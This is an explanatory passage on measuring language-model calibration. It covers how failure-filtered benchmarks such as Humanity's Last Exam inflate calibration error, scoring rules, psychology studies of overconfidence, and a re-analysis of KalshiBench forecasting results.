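Comparing models with similar accuracy gives better evidence. Two entries on the Scale Labs leaderboard have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Two others, with accuracies of 20.3% and 21.6%, have errors of 34 and 72. So a high error is not inevitable on a filtered set. Differences this large probably come mostly from how much confidence the models state, although in principle the better-calibrated model could just share fewer errors with the filter models. Such differences appeared within months of HLE's release. Han (2025) reported in *How Calibrated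 Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors.

### How a filter concentrates wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps the questions models get wrong also keeps questions whose official answer is incorrect, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

The better the filter model, the larger the share of surviving questions that have wrong answer keys. Suppose 2 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key that no model matches. If the filter model gets 70% of the other 98 right, the filter keeps 29.4 of them and both bad ones, so 2 of the 31.4 surviving questions, or about 6%, have wrong keys. If the model gets 95% right, only 4.9 of the 98 survive, and wrong keys make up 2 out of 6.9, or 29%.

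HLE's filter rejected about four in five attempts. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would make up 1,400 of the 13,000 questions sent to review, or 11%. The instructions did not require reviewers to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The builders later paid for error reports and hired students to solve samples of the questions. After this work, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of the public set, and to about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

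When a question's answer key is wrong, every model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Wrong keys therefore also raise the calibration error. If 15% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would have an accuracy of 85% and appear overconfident by 15 percentage points.

### Calibration before and after repair

Zhai and colleagues, from Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each problem and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. They verified 668 questions as correct. In the second, two teams of experts independently repaired questions that seemed fixable, and the reviewers chose or combined the repairs, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the experts could not settle whether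 they were sound.

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which HLE's scoring ignores, so the total overstates the number of errors that affected scores. The table compares results before and after the revisions, on all text-only questions and on those where the problem or the answer changed. All figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy, all | Calibration error, all | Accuracy, repaired | Calibration error, repaired |
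|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |
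| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 |

Zhai and colleagues give the overall gain in accuracy as 7 to 10 points, although DeepSeek's is slightly larger. Calibration error also fell by 7 to 10 points for every model, because average confidence over the full set stayed nearly constant while more of the confident answers now matched the answer key. On questions where the problem statement was faulty, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair, which suggests that the models had detected the faults to some extent.

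Most of the measured overconfidence remained after the repairs, and every model's calibration error on the full set was still at least 32. Bad answer keys therefore explain part of HLE's high calibration errors, but not most of them, unless many of the 689 uncertain questions also have bad keys.

The figures are also consistent with the selection arithmetic. They imply that the repaired questions were about a quarter of the set, and that GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the other questions right, compared with 52% of the repaired ones. The repaired questions were easier than the rest for all seven models, though only barely for Gemini 3 Pro. We would expect this if easy questions had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong. Another possible explanation is that the experts, who had access to models' answers when they made the repairs, biased the new keys towards the answers models tend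 to give.

### Squared, log and absolute loss on a filtered set

The 300 questions from the half-shared example show how the losses behave after filtering. The honest reporter below is the calibrated model, which states 90% and 50%. The other two reporters give the same answers, but one always states 99% and the other always states 10%.

| | Squared: all 1,000 | Squared: filtered 300 | Log: all 1,000 | Log: filtered 300 | Absolute: all 1,000 | Absolute: filtered 300 |
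|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.170 | 0.283 | 0.509 | 0.797 | 0.340 | 0.507 |
| Always 99% | 0.294 | 0.702 | 1.389 | 3.303 | 0.304 | 0.712 |
| Always 10% | 0.570 | 0.237 | 1.643 | 0.728 | 0.660 | 0.327 |

On the filtered set, the model that always states 10% beats the honest one on all three losses, including squared and log loss, which are strictly proper. Those two still reward accurate probabilities, but the accurate probabilities for these 300 questions are 45% and 25% instead of 90% and 50%. A model that stated those would have the lowest squared loss, 0.198, but it would need information about the filter to do so. A developer who adjusted a model's confidence to score well on HLE could therefore make it underconfident on ordinary questions, where always stating 10% has by far the worst squared loss in the table.

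Log loss on a filtered set depends mostly on the confident misses. Suppose the honest reporter stated 99.9% on the 50 of 300 questions where it had stated 90%. Its average log loss would rise from 0.80 to 1.21, and the 27 or 28 wrong answers among those 50 would account for more than half of the total. Its average squared loss would rise only from 0.283 to 0.300, because the squared loss on a single answer cannot exceed 1. HLE also treats a missing confidence as 100%, so one wrong answer without a number would make the average log loss infinite unless the probabilities were clipped.

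Squared loss has the opposite weakness. As in the 100-question quiz, it barely separates degrees of extreme overconfidence. If a model with GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7% always states 95%, its squared loss is 0.88 and its log loss is 2.9. If it always states 99%, these rise to 0.95 and 4.5.

Absolute loss penalises overconfidence on HLE only while a model gets less than half the questions right, because of the factor (r − p)(1 − 2p) from the 100-question quiz. In the table, it ranks the 99% reporter ahead of the honest one on all 1,000 questions but behind it on the filtered 300. The best models now score above 50% on HLE itself, so a leaderboard that used absolute loss would penalise weaker models for overstating their confidence and reward the strongest for doing so. If a model at 36% accuracy adds 10 points to every confidence, its absolute loss rises by 0.028. The same change lowers the loss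 by 0.010 at 54.8% accuracy and by 0.06 at 80%, the best score on HLE-Diamond.

### Calibration error and hallucination

Phan and colleagues treat high calibration error on HLE as a sign of hallucination, meaning that a model produces plausible falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, object that calibration error measures only how well a model estimates its accuracy after it has answered. They cite the extreme cases already described for ConfidenceBench, where a model that is always wrong can have no calibration error and one that is always right can have the largest possible. They add that in many applications withholding an answer is better than giving it with a warning, especially to users who ignore warnings.

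HLE's main metric is accuracy, and "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so the best strategy for a high score is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match it, which would test how a model acts on its uncertainty.

Their objection applies better to the metric in general than to HLE's first results. GPT-4o was right 2.7% of the time, too rarely for underconfidence to produce its error of 89. Even if it had stated 0% on everything, its error could not have exceeded about 16, so it must have stated high confidence in wrong answers. At 55% accuracy, a large error could come from overconfidence or underconfidence, and evaluators need the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) to know which.

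### Filtered sets as stress tests

Matta and colleagues argue that calibration is a property of a model together with a distribution of questions, not of a model alone. Their proof keeps only a calibrated model's wrong answers, as in the first filter above. The calibration error on those answers is positive unless the model stated 0% on all of them. The same problem can arise without deliberate selection, because a model calibrated over a whole benchmark may be badly miscalibrated on one topic or level of difficulty.

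A filtered set can still be used to compare confidence methods, as their own experiment shows. They tested an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA. Its stated confidence had an RMS calibration error of 0.778 and an AUROC of 0.559, little better than chance. They also sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed with a given answer as its confidence. This lowered the error to 0.251 and raised AUROC to 0.825. SimpleQA's filter may have inflated both calibration errors, so neither shows how well calibrated the model would be on ordinary factual questions. But both methods were tested on the same questions, and the second was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

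The main argument for filtered sets is that they test models where mistakes are most likely. A researcher who consults a model about an unsolved problem is asking something closer to HLE than to trivia. Phan and colleagues argue that a model facing such questions should recognise its uncertainty, and a model that states 90% on nearly all of them has failed to do so, however much the filter lowered its accuracy. Models may get too few ordinary questions wrong to reveal the problem. If a model is right on 98% of a trivia set, 1,000 questions yield only 20 mistakes to study.

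Evaluators can use this kind of stress test to compare models on the same questions, provided that none of those models was used to filter the questions. The test can't show how far a user should trust a stated 90% in everyday use. Measuring that requires a set of questions selected without looking at the answers. Psychologists who studied human overconfidence found that the choice between the two kinds of set could change their conclusions.

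## City sizes and life tables: calibration on questions not selected to defeat the answerer

In a 1991 study, three psychologists gave the same students two sets of questions. The students' average confidence almost exactly matched their accuracy on questions drawn at random from a defined domain, but exceeded it by 14 percentage points on an ordinary general-knowledge quiz. Psychologists spent the following decade arguing over whether the gap came from how the quiz questions were selected or how difficult they were. The same question arises when language models look overconfident on a benchmark.

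### An experiment with German cities

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They formed every possible pair, which gave 300 questions such as whether Solingen or Heidelberg has more inhabitants. For comparison, they took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered all 350 questions and marked their confidence in each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

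| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (50 questions) | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
| City pairs (300 questions) | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |

Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed overconfidence to how the questions were chosen, whereas many psychologists had attributed it to a flaw in reasoning, such as a habit of searching memory only for evidence that supports the chosen answer. A student who doesn't know the populations of two German cities can use a clue, such as whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top German division. When only one of the two cities had a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. A student who relies on this clue and states 91% is therefore calibrated over randomly drawn pairs. But a quiz-setter who likes surprising answers will include too many pairs for which the clue fails, and the student, who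 still states 91%, will be overconfident. Such a quiz-setter is more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is further north than to ask the same about Berlin and Rome, for example, because most people wrongly believe that New York is further north than Rome.

The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam has the same effect, but a quiz-setter who likes surprising answers can produce it without first testing the questions on anyone.

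Telling half the students about the overconfidence found in earlier studies made no difference to their confidence. Yet the students seemed to know that quizzes are tricky. After every 50 questions they estimated how many they had got right, and their estimates were too low by about one on the general-knowledge set and about nine on the city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people base such totals on their experience of past quizzes, and their confidence in a single answer on clues about the subject. An estimated total is therefore a poor substitute for confidence in each answer.

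The researchers also tested whether the subject of cities mattered by picking 50 city questions that students had got right as often as the 50 general-knowledge questions. The overconfidence came back, so the subject matter is an unlikely explanation. But this test can't separate selection from difficulty, because city questions picked for their low success rates are both selected and hard.

A second experiment with 97 students and a new random sample of 21 cities gave gaps of +2.8 points on city pairs and +15.4 on general knowledge. The difference between −0.9 and +2.8 could easily be luck. Each of the 25 cities in the first experiment appears in 24 pairs, so a widely shared mistake about one city affects 24 questions, and the 300 pairs are much less informative than 300 independent questions would be.

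The students were not calibrated at every level of confidence, even on the city pairs. When they stated 100%, they were right on 90.8% of the city pairs (compared with 72.4% of the general knowledge questions). Underconfidence at the lower end of the scale cancelled out this overconfidence in the average.

### Selection or difficulty

The general-knowledge questions were also much harder than the city pairs, and psychologists already knew of the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty and to turn into underconfidence on easy questions. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) argued that difficulty was the main cause of overconfidence and that random sampling did not remove it. They cited a 1992 study in which Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of US states at random and asked which had the larger population.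 Mean confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68%. They also cited a summary of 25 sets of randomly sampled questions. All five sets with accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, averaging 7 points, and all four with accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, averaging 5 points. Harvey (1997) also concluded in a review that some overconfidence remains on representative questions.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) replied in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that much of the hard-easy effect is statistical, and that part of it comes from chance variation in scores. Suppose that people have a true accuracy of 75% on two quizzes and state 75% confidence on every question. If they happen to score 70% on one quiz and 80% on the other, the first looks harder and shows 5 points of overconfidence, while the second looks easier and shows 5 points of underconfidence.

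The ends of the scale add to the effect. If the scale starts at 50%, someone who means 50% but marks it carelessly can only err upwards, and someone who means 100% can only err downwards. Random slips therefore raise average confidence on very hard questions and lower it on very easy ones. Regression to the mean also contributes, because confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so the sets with the lowest accuracy will tend to be those whose difficulty people underestimated.

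Juslin and colleagues then collected results from 95 selected question sets and 35 representative ones. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the representative ones, so the average gaps were 9 points and 1 point. To separate selection from difficulty, they compared hard sets of both kinds, matched for accuracy, which averaged 65%. The gap was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the representative ones.

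Selection therefore adds to overconfidence even when difficulty is the same, contrary to what Brenner and colleagues concluded four years earlier. But people were still overconfident on the hard representative sets, so random sampling doesn't guarantee a gap of zero between confidence and accuracy.

It is less certain how much of the remaining hard-easy effect is statistical. In 17 representative sets from the researchers' own laboratory, a 10-point drop in accuracy was associated with a rise in overconfidence of about 6 points. After corrections for luck and for the ends of the scale, the rise fell to 2 points and was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that each correction rests on assumptions and that errors could accumulate when the corrections are combined.

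An evaluator has less need to settle this than a psychologist does. Brenner and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who tells a client that the chance of winning is 99%, when only 75% of the lawyer's 99% predictions come true. The client has reason to complain whether the cause is wishful thinking or careless use of the scale. Luck is different because it won't affect the next client in the same way. Juslin and colleagues removed its effect by splitting each set of questions, measuring difficulty on one part and the gap between confidence and accuracy on the other. Evaluators can do the same when they compare a model's overconfidence on hard and easy topics.

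### Eleven language models on six question sets

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the hard-easy effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The table gives averages for each question set, calculated from the study's separate results for the 11 models.

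| | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (law-school logic puzzles) | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ (true/false trivia) | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |

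The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, though the gap doesn't follow accuracy exactly. The overall gap of 9 points is an average that depends on the mix of sets the researchers chose. If each set had equal weight, for example, confidence would be about 80% and accuracy about 73%.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, four models were right more than 95% of the time, and the other seven were right between 29% and 45% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was overconfident by 51 points and o3 was underconfident by 15, so the average of +25 points describes neither model.

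Other studies found that models adjust too little for difficulty. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reported that three earlier models were less sensitive to difficulty than people are. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a command-line task before starting it. Every model gave lower estimates on the harder of two benchmarks, but its estimates fell by less than its success rate. Overconfidence grew from 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, and from 38 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B, the worst.

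### LifeEval: confidence against a calculated chance

Comparisons between reading comprehension and logic puzzles can't isolate difficulty, since the tasks differ in many other ways. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, which keeps the task the same and changes only the difficulty. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

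The researchers could calculate the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For each sex, these give q(i), the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. If a person has already reached age a, the chance of surviving to age i is

S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a + 1)) × … × (1 − q(i − 1)).

The chance that a guess of g is within w years of the truth is then the sum of S(i) × q(i) over every age i from g − w to g + w. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances of dying at 90, 91 and 92 are 20%, 25% and 30%. For someone who has reached 90, the chance that a guess of 91 is within one year of the truth is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.3, or 58%.

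On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, while the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Luck can't have caused this hard-easy effect, because the researchers scored each guess by its calculated chance of being right rather than by a single outcome. Random errors in the stated probabilities could still have contributed, since a true chance of 9.6% leaves much more room for error above than below.

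The five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a mean ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Their guesses were almost equally good, with a mean true chance of being right of 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models, so the difference in ECE comes almost entirely from the stated confidence. The correlation between stated confidence and true chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

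Michael and colleagues also calculated how much overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A slope of 1 means that a model's confidence doesn't change with difficulty, so each extra point of difficulty adds a point of overconfidence. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

Some models may have memorised the life tables. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to examine the models' written reasoning, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 71% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the same share from DeepSeek-R1, and half of those from o3. Among responses with no such evidence, the reasoning models were still better calibrated than the chat models, with a mean ECE of 0.044 against 0.133. But each of those three models had fewer than 50 responses left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because it had 692 responses without signs of memorisation,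 with an ECE of 0.037. GPT-4o had the lowest ECE of the chat models on their own remaining responses, at 0.084.

Good calibration on LifeEval didn't carry over to other tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.39 on the logic puzzles, where it stated 81% confidence and was right 42% of the time. The uncertainty in LifeEval is about the world, and a model can estimate it from population statistics. A logic puzzle has a definite answer, so the model has to judge whether its own reasoning contains a mistake.

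### Distance from a known probability

When the true chance p is known, the absolute distance |r − p| between it and the stated confidence r is a sound measure of error, because it is zero when the model states p and grows as r moves away from p in either direction. Absolute loss, |r − y|, instead compares r with the outcome y, and LifeEval's averages show how much this difference matters. For simplicity, the table treats all questions with the same margin as having the same true chance.

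| | Distance from true chance | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest questions (true chance 9.6%) | | | |
| States 9.6% | 0 | 0.174 | 0.087 |
| States 34.2%, the models' average | 0.246 | 0.372 | 0.147 |
| States 0% | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Easiest questions (true chance 92%) | | | |
| States 92% | 0 | 0.147 | 0.074 |
| States 80.5%, the models' average | 0.115 | 0.244 | 0.087 |
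| States 100% | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The distance and the squared loss are both lowest when the model states the true chance. Absolute loss is lowest when the model states 0% on the hardest questions and 100% on the easiest, so it would reward a model for claiming certainty about when a stranger will die.

Measuring the distance between the stated probability and the known chance also catches errors that ECE misses. If half the questions have a true chance of 10% and half have a true chance of 90%, a model that always states 50% has an ECE of zero but an average distance of 40 points.

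Other distances are equally sound but weight errors differently. Squared distance, (r − p)², is the part of the expected squared loss that a better report could have avoided. The corresponding quantity for log loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)). On LifeEval's hardest questions, stating 34.2% gives an expected log loss of 0.481, while stating the true chance of 9.6% gives 0.316. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.165. Stating 100% when the true chance is 99% is as bad as stating 51% when it is 50% by absolute or squared distance, but the KL divergence is infinite for the first error and about 0.0002 for the second. An evaluator who knows the true chances must still decide how much errors near certainty matter.

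Dai, Tang and colleagues chose KL divergence for *ProbabilityBench*, an October 2026 benchmark that uses three simulated settings where the true chances are known. In one, a memo describes a company's cash flow and debts but leaves out some of the factors that determine whether it will default. The simulation includes those factors, so the researchers can calculate the exact chance of default given the memo, which is 12.3% in one example. The models have to learn the relationships from example memos with known outcomes. Among 16 models given 25 examples per case, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true chances for peer-review decisions, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest for credit risk and for detecting hidden messages.

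Both benchmarks depend on formulas or simulations that most questions don't have. An evaluator could instead estimate p from repeated observations, but with only a few repetitions, absolute distance still has the flaw of absolute loss. If an event has a 90% chance of happening in each of six independent trials, it happens in all six 53% of the time. The median observed frequency is therefore 100%, and a model minimises its expected distance from that frequency by stating 100%. With ten trials, the median and the best report are both 90%. Squared distance avoids the problem with any number of trials, because its best report is the mean observed frequency, which is always p.

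### What representative questions change about the metrics

The signed gap estimates the overconfidence a group of users will meet if it is measured on a random sample of the questions they ask, but it is of little use for predicting this if the questions were filtered by model failures. For a model with 80% accuracy, it takes about 400 independent questions to get a 95% range of roughly ±4 points. The range is about ±10 points for a model with accuracy near 50% on the 86 logic puzzles.

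Overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel in the average gap, as they did on ConfidenceBench. LifeEval's gap averages 7 points but ranges from 25 points of overconfidence on the hardest questions to 11 or 12 points of underconfidence on the easiest.

Squared loss is also easier to interpret on a representative sample, because the probabilities that minimise its expected value are the ones that hold for the users' own questions. A developer can therefore improve a model's score without making the model less reliable in use. In the previous section's filtered example, a model that always stated 10% scored better than the honest one.

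Absolute loss becomes more misleading as models improve. Representative questions include many that a model answers correctly, and overstating confidence lowers absolute loss whenever accuracy is above one half. Two models' results on SciQ illustrate the problem. The published tables don't give their confidence on each question, so the calculation uses each model's average confidence in its place.

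| | Accuracy | Confidence | Absolute loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.1% | 82.7% | 0.186 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1% | 94.5% | 0.135 | 0.083 |

Absolute loss ranks the small Llama model first, although it makes nearly five times as many mistakes as o3 and is slightly overconfident. Squared loss ranks o3 first despite its considerable underconfidence. For calibrated models, absolute loss is exactly twice squared loss, so the rankings agree. But a representative sample doesn't make models calibrated, so an evaluator can't assume the rankings will agree.

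Even when questions are not selected to produce misses, a few wrong answers given with certainty can dominate log loss. The Konstanz students had a signed gap of only −0.9 points on randomly drawn city pairs, but 9.2% of the answers they called certain were wrong, so their log loss is infinite without clipping. Average log loss on the answers they called certain is 0.43 if 100% is replaced by 99%, and 0.64 if it is replaced by 99.9%. It would have been 0.31 if they had stated 90.8%. Their squared loss on the same answers is 0.092, compared with 0.084 if they had stated 90.8%.

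Whether this sensitivity is a defect depends on how much harm a confident mistake does. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) argue for penalising such mistakes heavily, because they are the errors that affect a user who acts only on very confident answers. They note that rare confident mistakes barely change ECE. If a model states 99.99% on 1,000 answers and gets five wrong, its ECE is about 0.005, but its error rate is 50 times the rate its stated confidence implies.

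### Questions nobody filtered can still be unrepresentative

A question set with no tricks or model-based filters may still not be a random sample of any wider set of questions. Wu and colleagues found near-zero ECE for larger models on MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical questions, while all 12 of their models had an ECE between 49% and 84% on SimpleQA. SimpleQA's partial filter may explain some of that difference. But the MedQA result doesn't show how well calibrated the same models would be on the medical questions that patients or doctors type into them, which rarely come with a list of options.

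The question sets used by Michael and colleagues have similar limits. Examiners write SAT and LSAT questions to separate strong candidates from weak ones, rather than sampling the reading or reasoning that people do. In HaluEval, the researchers supplied a mix of true and deliberately false answers, so the 52% accuracy reflects that mix and not any model's ability. LifeEval covers a grid of ages and margins, with no attempt to match how often people would ask about each.

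Cleaning the data can also select questions. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions for which all 11 models gave a usable response, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also discarded 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", which removed cases where a model expressed doubt. If models hedge or break the required format more often when a question is hard for them, the remaining questions are too easy.

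Selection can also make a model look underconfident. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage use the example of a clue that a city with one of the world's busiest airports is probably larger than one without. Among the 50 largest US cities, this clue is right 60% of the time. If an experimenter picks pairs where it fails, such as Atlanta and Baltimore, people who rely on it and state 60% confidence will look overconfident. The same people will look underconfident if the experimenter picks pairs where it works. To avoid both, Dhami and colleagues recommend defining the population first, then drawing a random sample large enough to reflect it.

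Brenner and colleagues object that it is unclear which population of questions makes up a meaningful domain. All pairs of large German cities are easy to list, but few people need to compare two cities chosen at random. For a language model with a known group of users, the natural population is the questions those users ask, and an evaluator can sample them from usage records before looking at any answers. The sample may be hard, because people often consult a model when they are unsure themselves, but it still represents that group's questions. The results apply to other groups only if their questions are similar.

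Brenner and colleagues suggest replacing almanac questions with natural predictions about things like the weather, the stock market or sports results. Nobody can select these questions for their surprising answers, because the answers don't exist yet. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates that compared the two kinds of question. Participants were right less often about upcoming basketball games than about general knowledge, but they were less overconfident about the games, which reversed the usual hard-easy effect.

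## KalshiBench: scoring forecasts of events not yet known to the model

KalshiBench, a benchmark from December 2025, tests language models on the kind of natural predictions that Brenner and colleagues suggested. It takes its questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where traders bet on events such as elections and sports results. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

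Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 1,531 yes/no questions whose outcomes became known between September 2021 and November 2025. The test used a random sample of 300 questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. In the sample, 40% of the events happened. Stating 40% every time would give a Brier score of 0.241, which is the baseline for each model's skill score.

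| | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 6% | 0.120 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −45% | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −44% | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 0.433 | −80% | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −41% | 0.284 |

Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident, that only Claude beats the base rate, and that extended reasoning worsens calibration. But the study's tables suggest that an ambiguity in the prompt caused much of the measured error.

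### An ambiguous number in the prompt

Each model was prompted to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the correct answer was "yes", as a number from 0 to 100. A model that gives an event a 10% chance should therefore answer "no" and write 10. Many models apparently wrote 90 instead, to mean 90% confidence in "no". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a number below 50 for only one of them. The scoring treated the other 230 as forecasts that the event would probably happen.

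Two published figures support this reading. For answers where GPT-5.2 wrote a number above 90, the calibration table gives an accuracy of 33.7%, but a separate table of mistakes implies that about 72% of those answers were right. The 33.7% is the share of those events that happened.

If the numbers express confidence in the chosen answer, we can recalculate the Brier scores from the tables. Let c be the confidence and y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², which equals the average of c², minus twice the average of c × y, plus the accuracy. For GPT-5.2, that is 0.662 − 1.068 + 0.653, or about 0.25.

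| | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Brier, published | Brier, recalculated | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 | 0.22 | +5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 | 0.22 | +9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 | 0.24 | +12 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 231 | 1 | 0.433 | 0.25 | +15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 | 0.26 | +16 |

On this reading, Claude and DeepSeek beat the base rate, Kimi roughly matches it, and the other two are slightly worse. The models are still overconfident by 5 to 16 points, although chance could move each gap by about 5 points either way. The evidence that reasoning increases overconfidence is much weaker. The three models that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning have the largest gaps, but they also come from different companies. Testing this would require running the same model with more and less reasoning.

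### Checking a forecaster against its own probabilities

As the 100-question quiz showed, a calibrated forecast of p has an expected squared loss of p(1 − p). The mean of p(1 − p) over all questions is therefore the Brier score that a forecaster should expect if its probabilities are right. A post from the forecasting platform Metaculus calls this the subjective expected score and proposes comparing it with the actual one. If the actual score is much higher, the forecaster is miscalibrated, and the evaluator can tell this without binning the forecasts.

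If Claude's probabilities on KalshiBench were calibrated, its expected Brier score would be about 0.174. Its actual score was 0.227. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster's score would have a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference of 0.053 is strong evidence of miscalibration. The expected score is the same whether a number means confidence in "yes" or in "no", because p(1 − p) doesn't change when p becomes 1 − p. The expected score is about 0.18 for DeepSeek, 0.14 for Kimi and GPT-5.2, and 0.13 for Qwen. All four models' recalculated scores are higher than their expected scores, so the overconfidence doesn't depend on how we read the prompt.

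The difference between the actual and implied scores equals the average of (1 − 2p)(y − p), where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It is positive when forecasts are too extreme and negative when they are too cautious. Forecasts of 50% contribute nothing, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets a perfect result of zero whatever the outcomes.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose a forecaster says 10% for events with a 20% chance, and 30% for equally many events with a 10% chance. The implied and expected actual scores are both 0.15, even though the forecaster rates the less likely events as more likely. The check can reveal miscalibration, but passing it doesn't prove calibration. It also isn't a proper score for ranking forecasters.

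### Newer models and larger benchmarks

In 2026, models forecast better on other benchmarks than on KalshiBench, but their calibration still varied widely. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, with searches limited to material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar Brier scores, 0.173 and 0.181, but their ECEs were 0.058 and 0.110. With this many questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 to 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore compatible with good calibration, while Opus 5.5's ECE was only slightly lower than Opus 4.5's on KalshiBench, which used different questions.

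Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked models for a single probability, which avoids KalshiBench's ambiguity. They used 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and gave the models no search tools. On events after the training cutoffs, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Newer versions were no better, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions.

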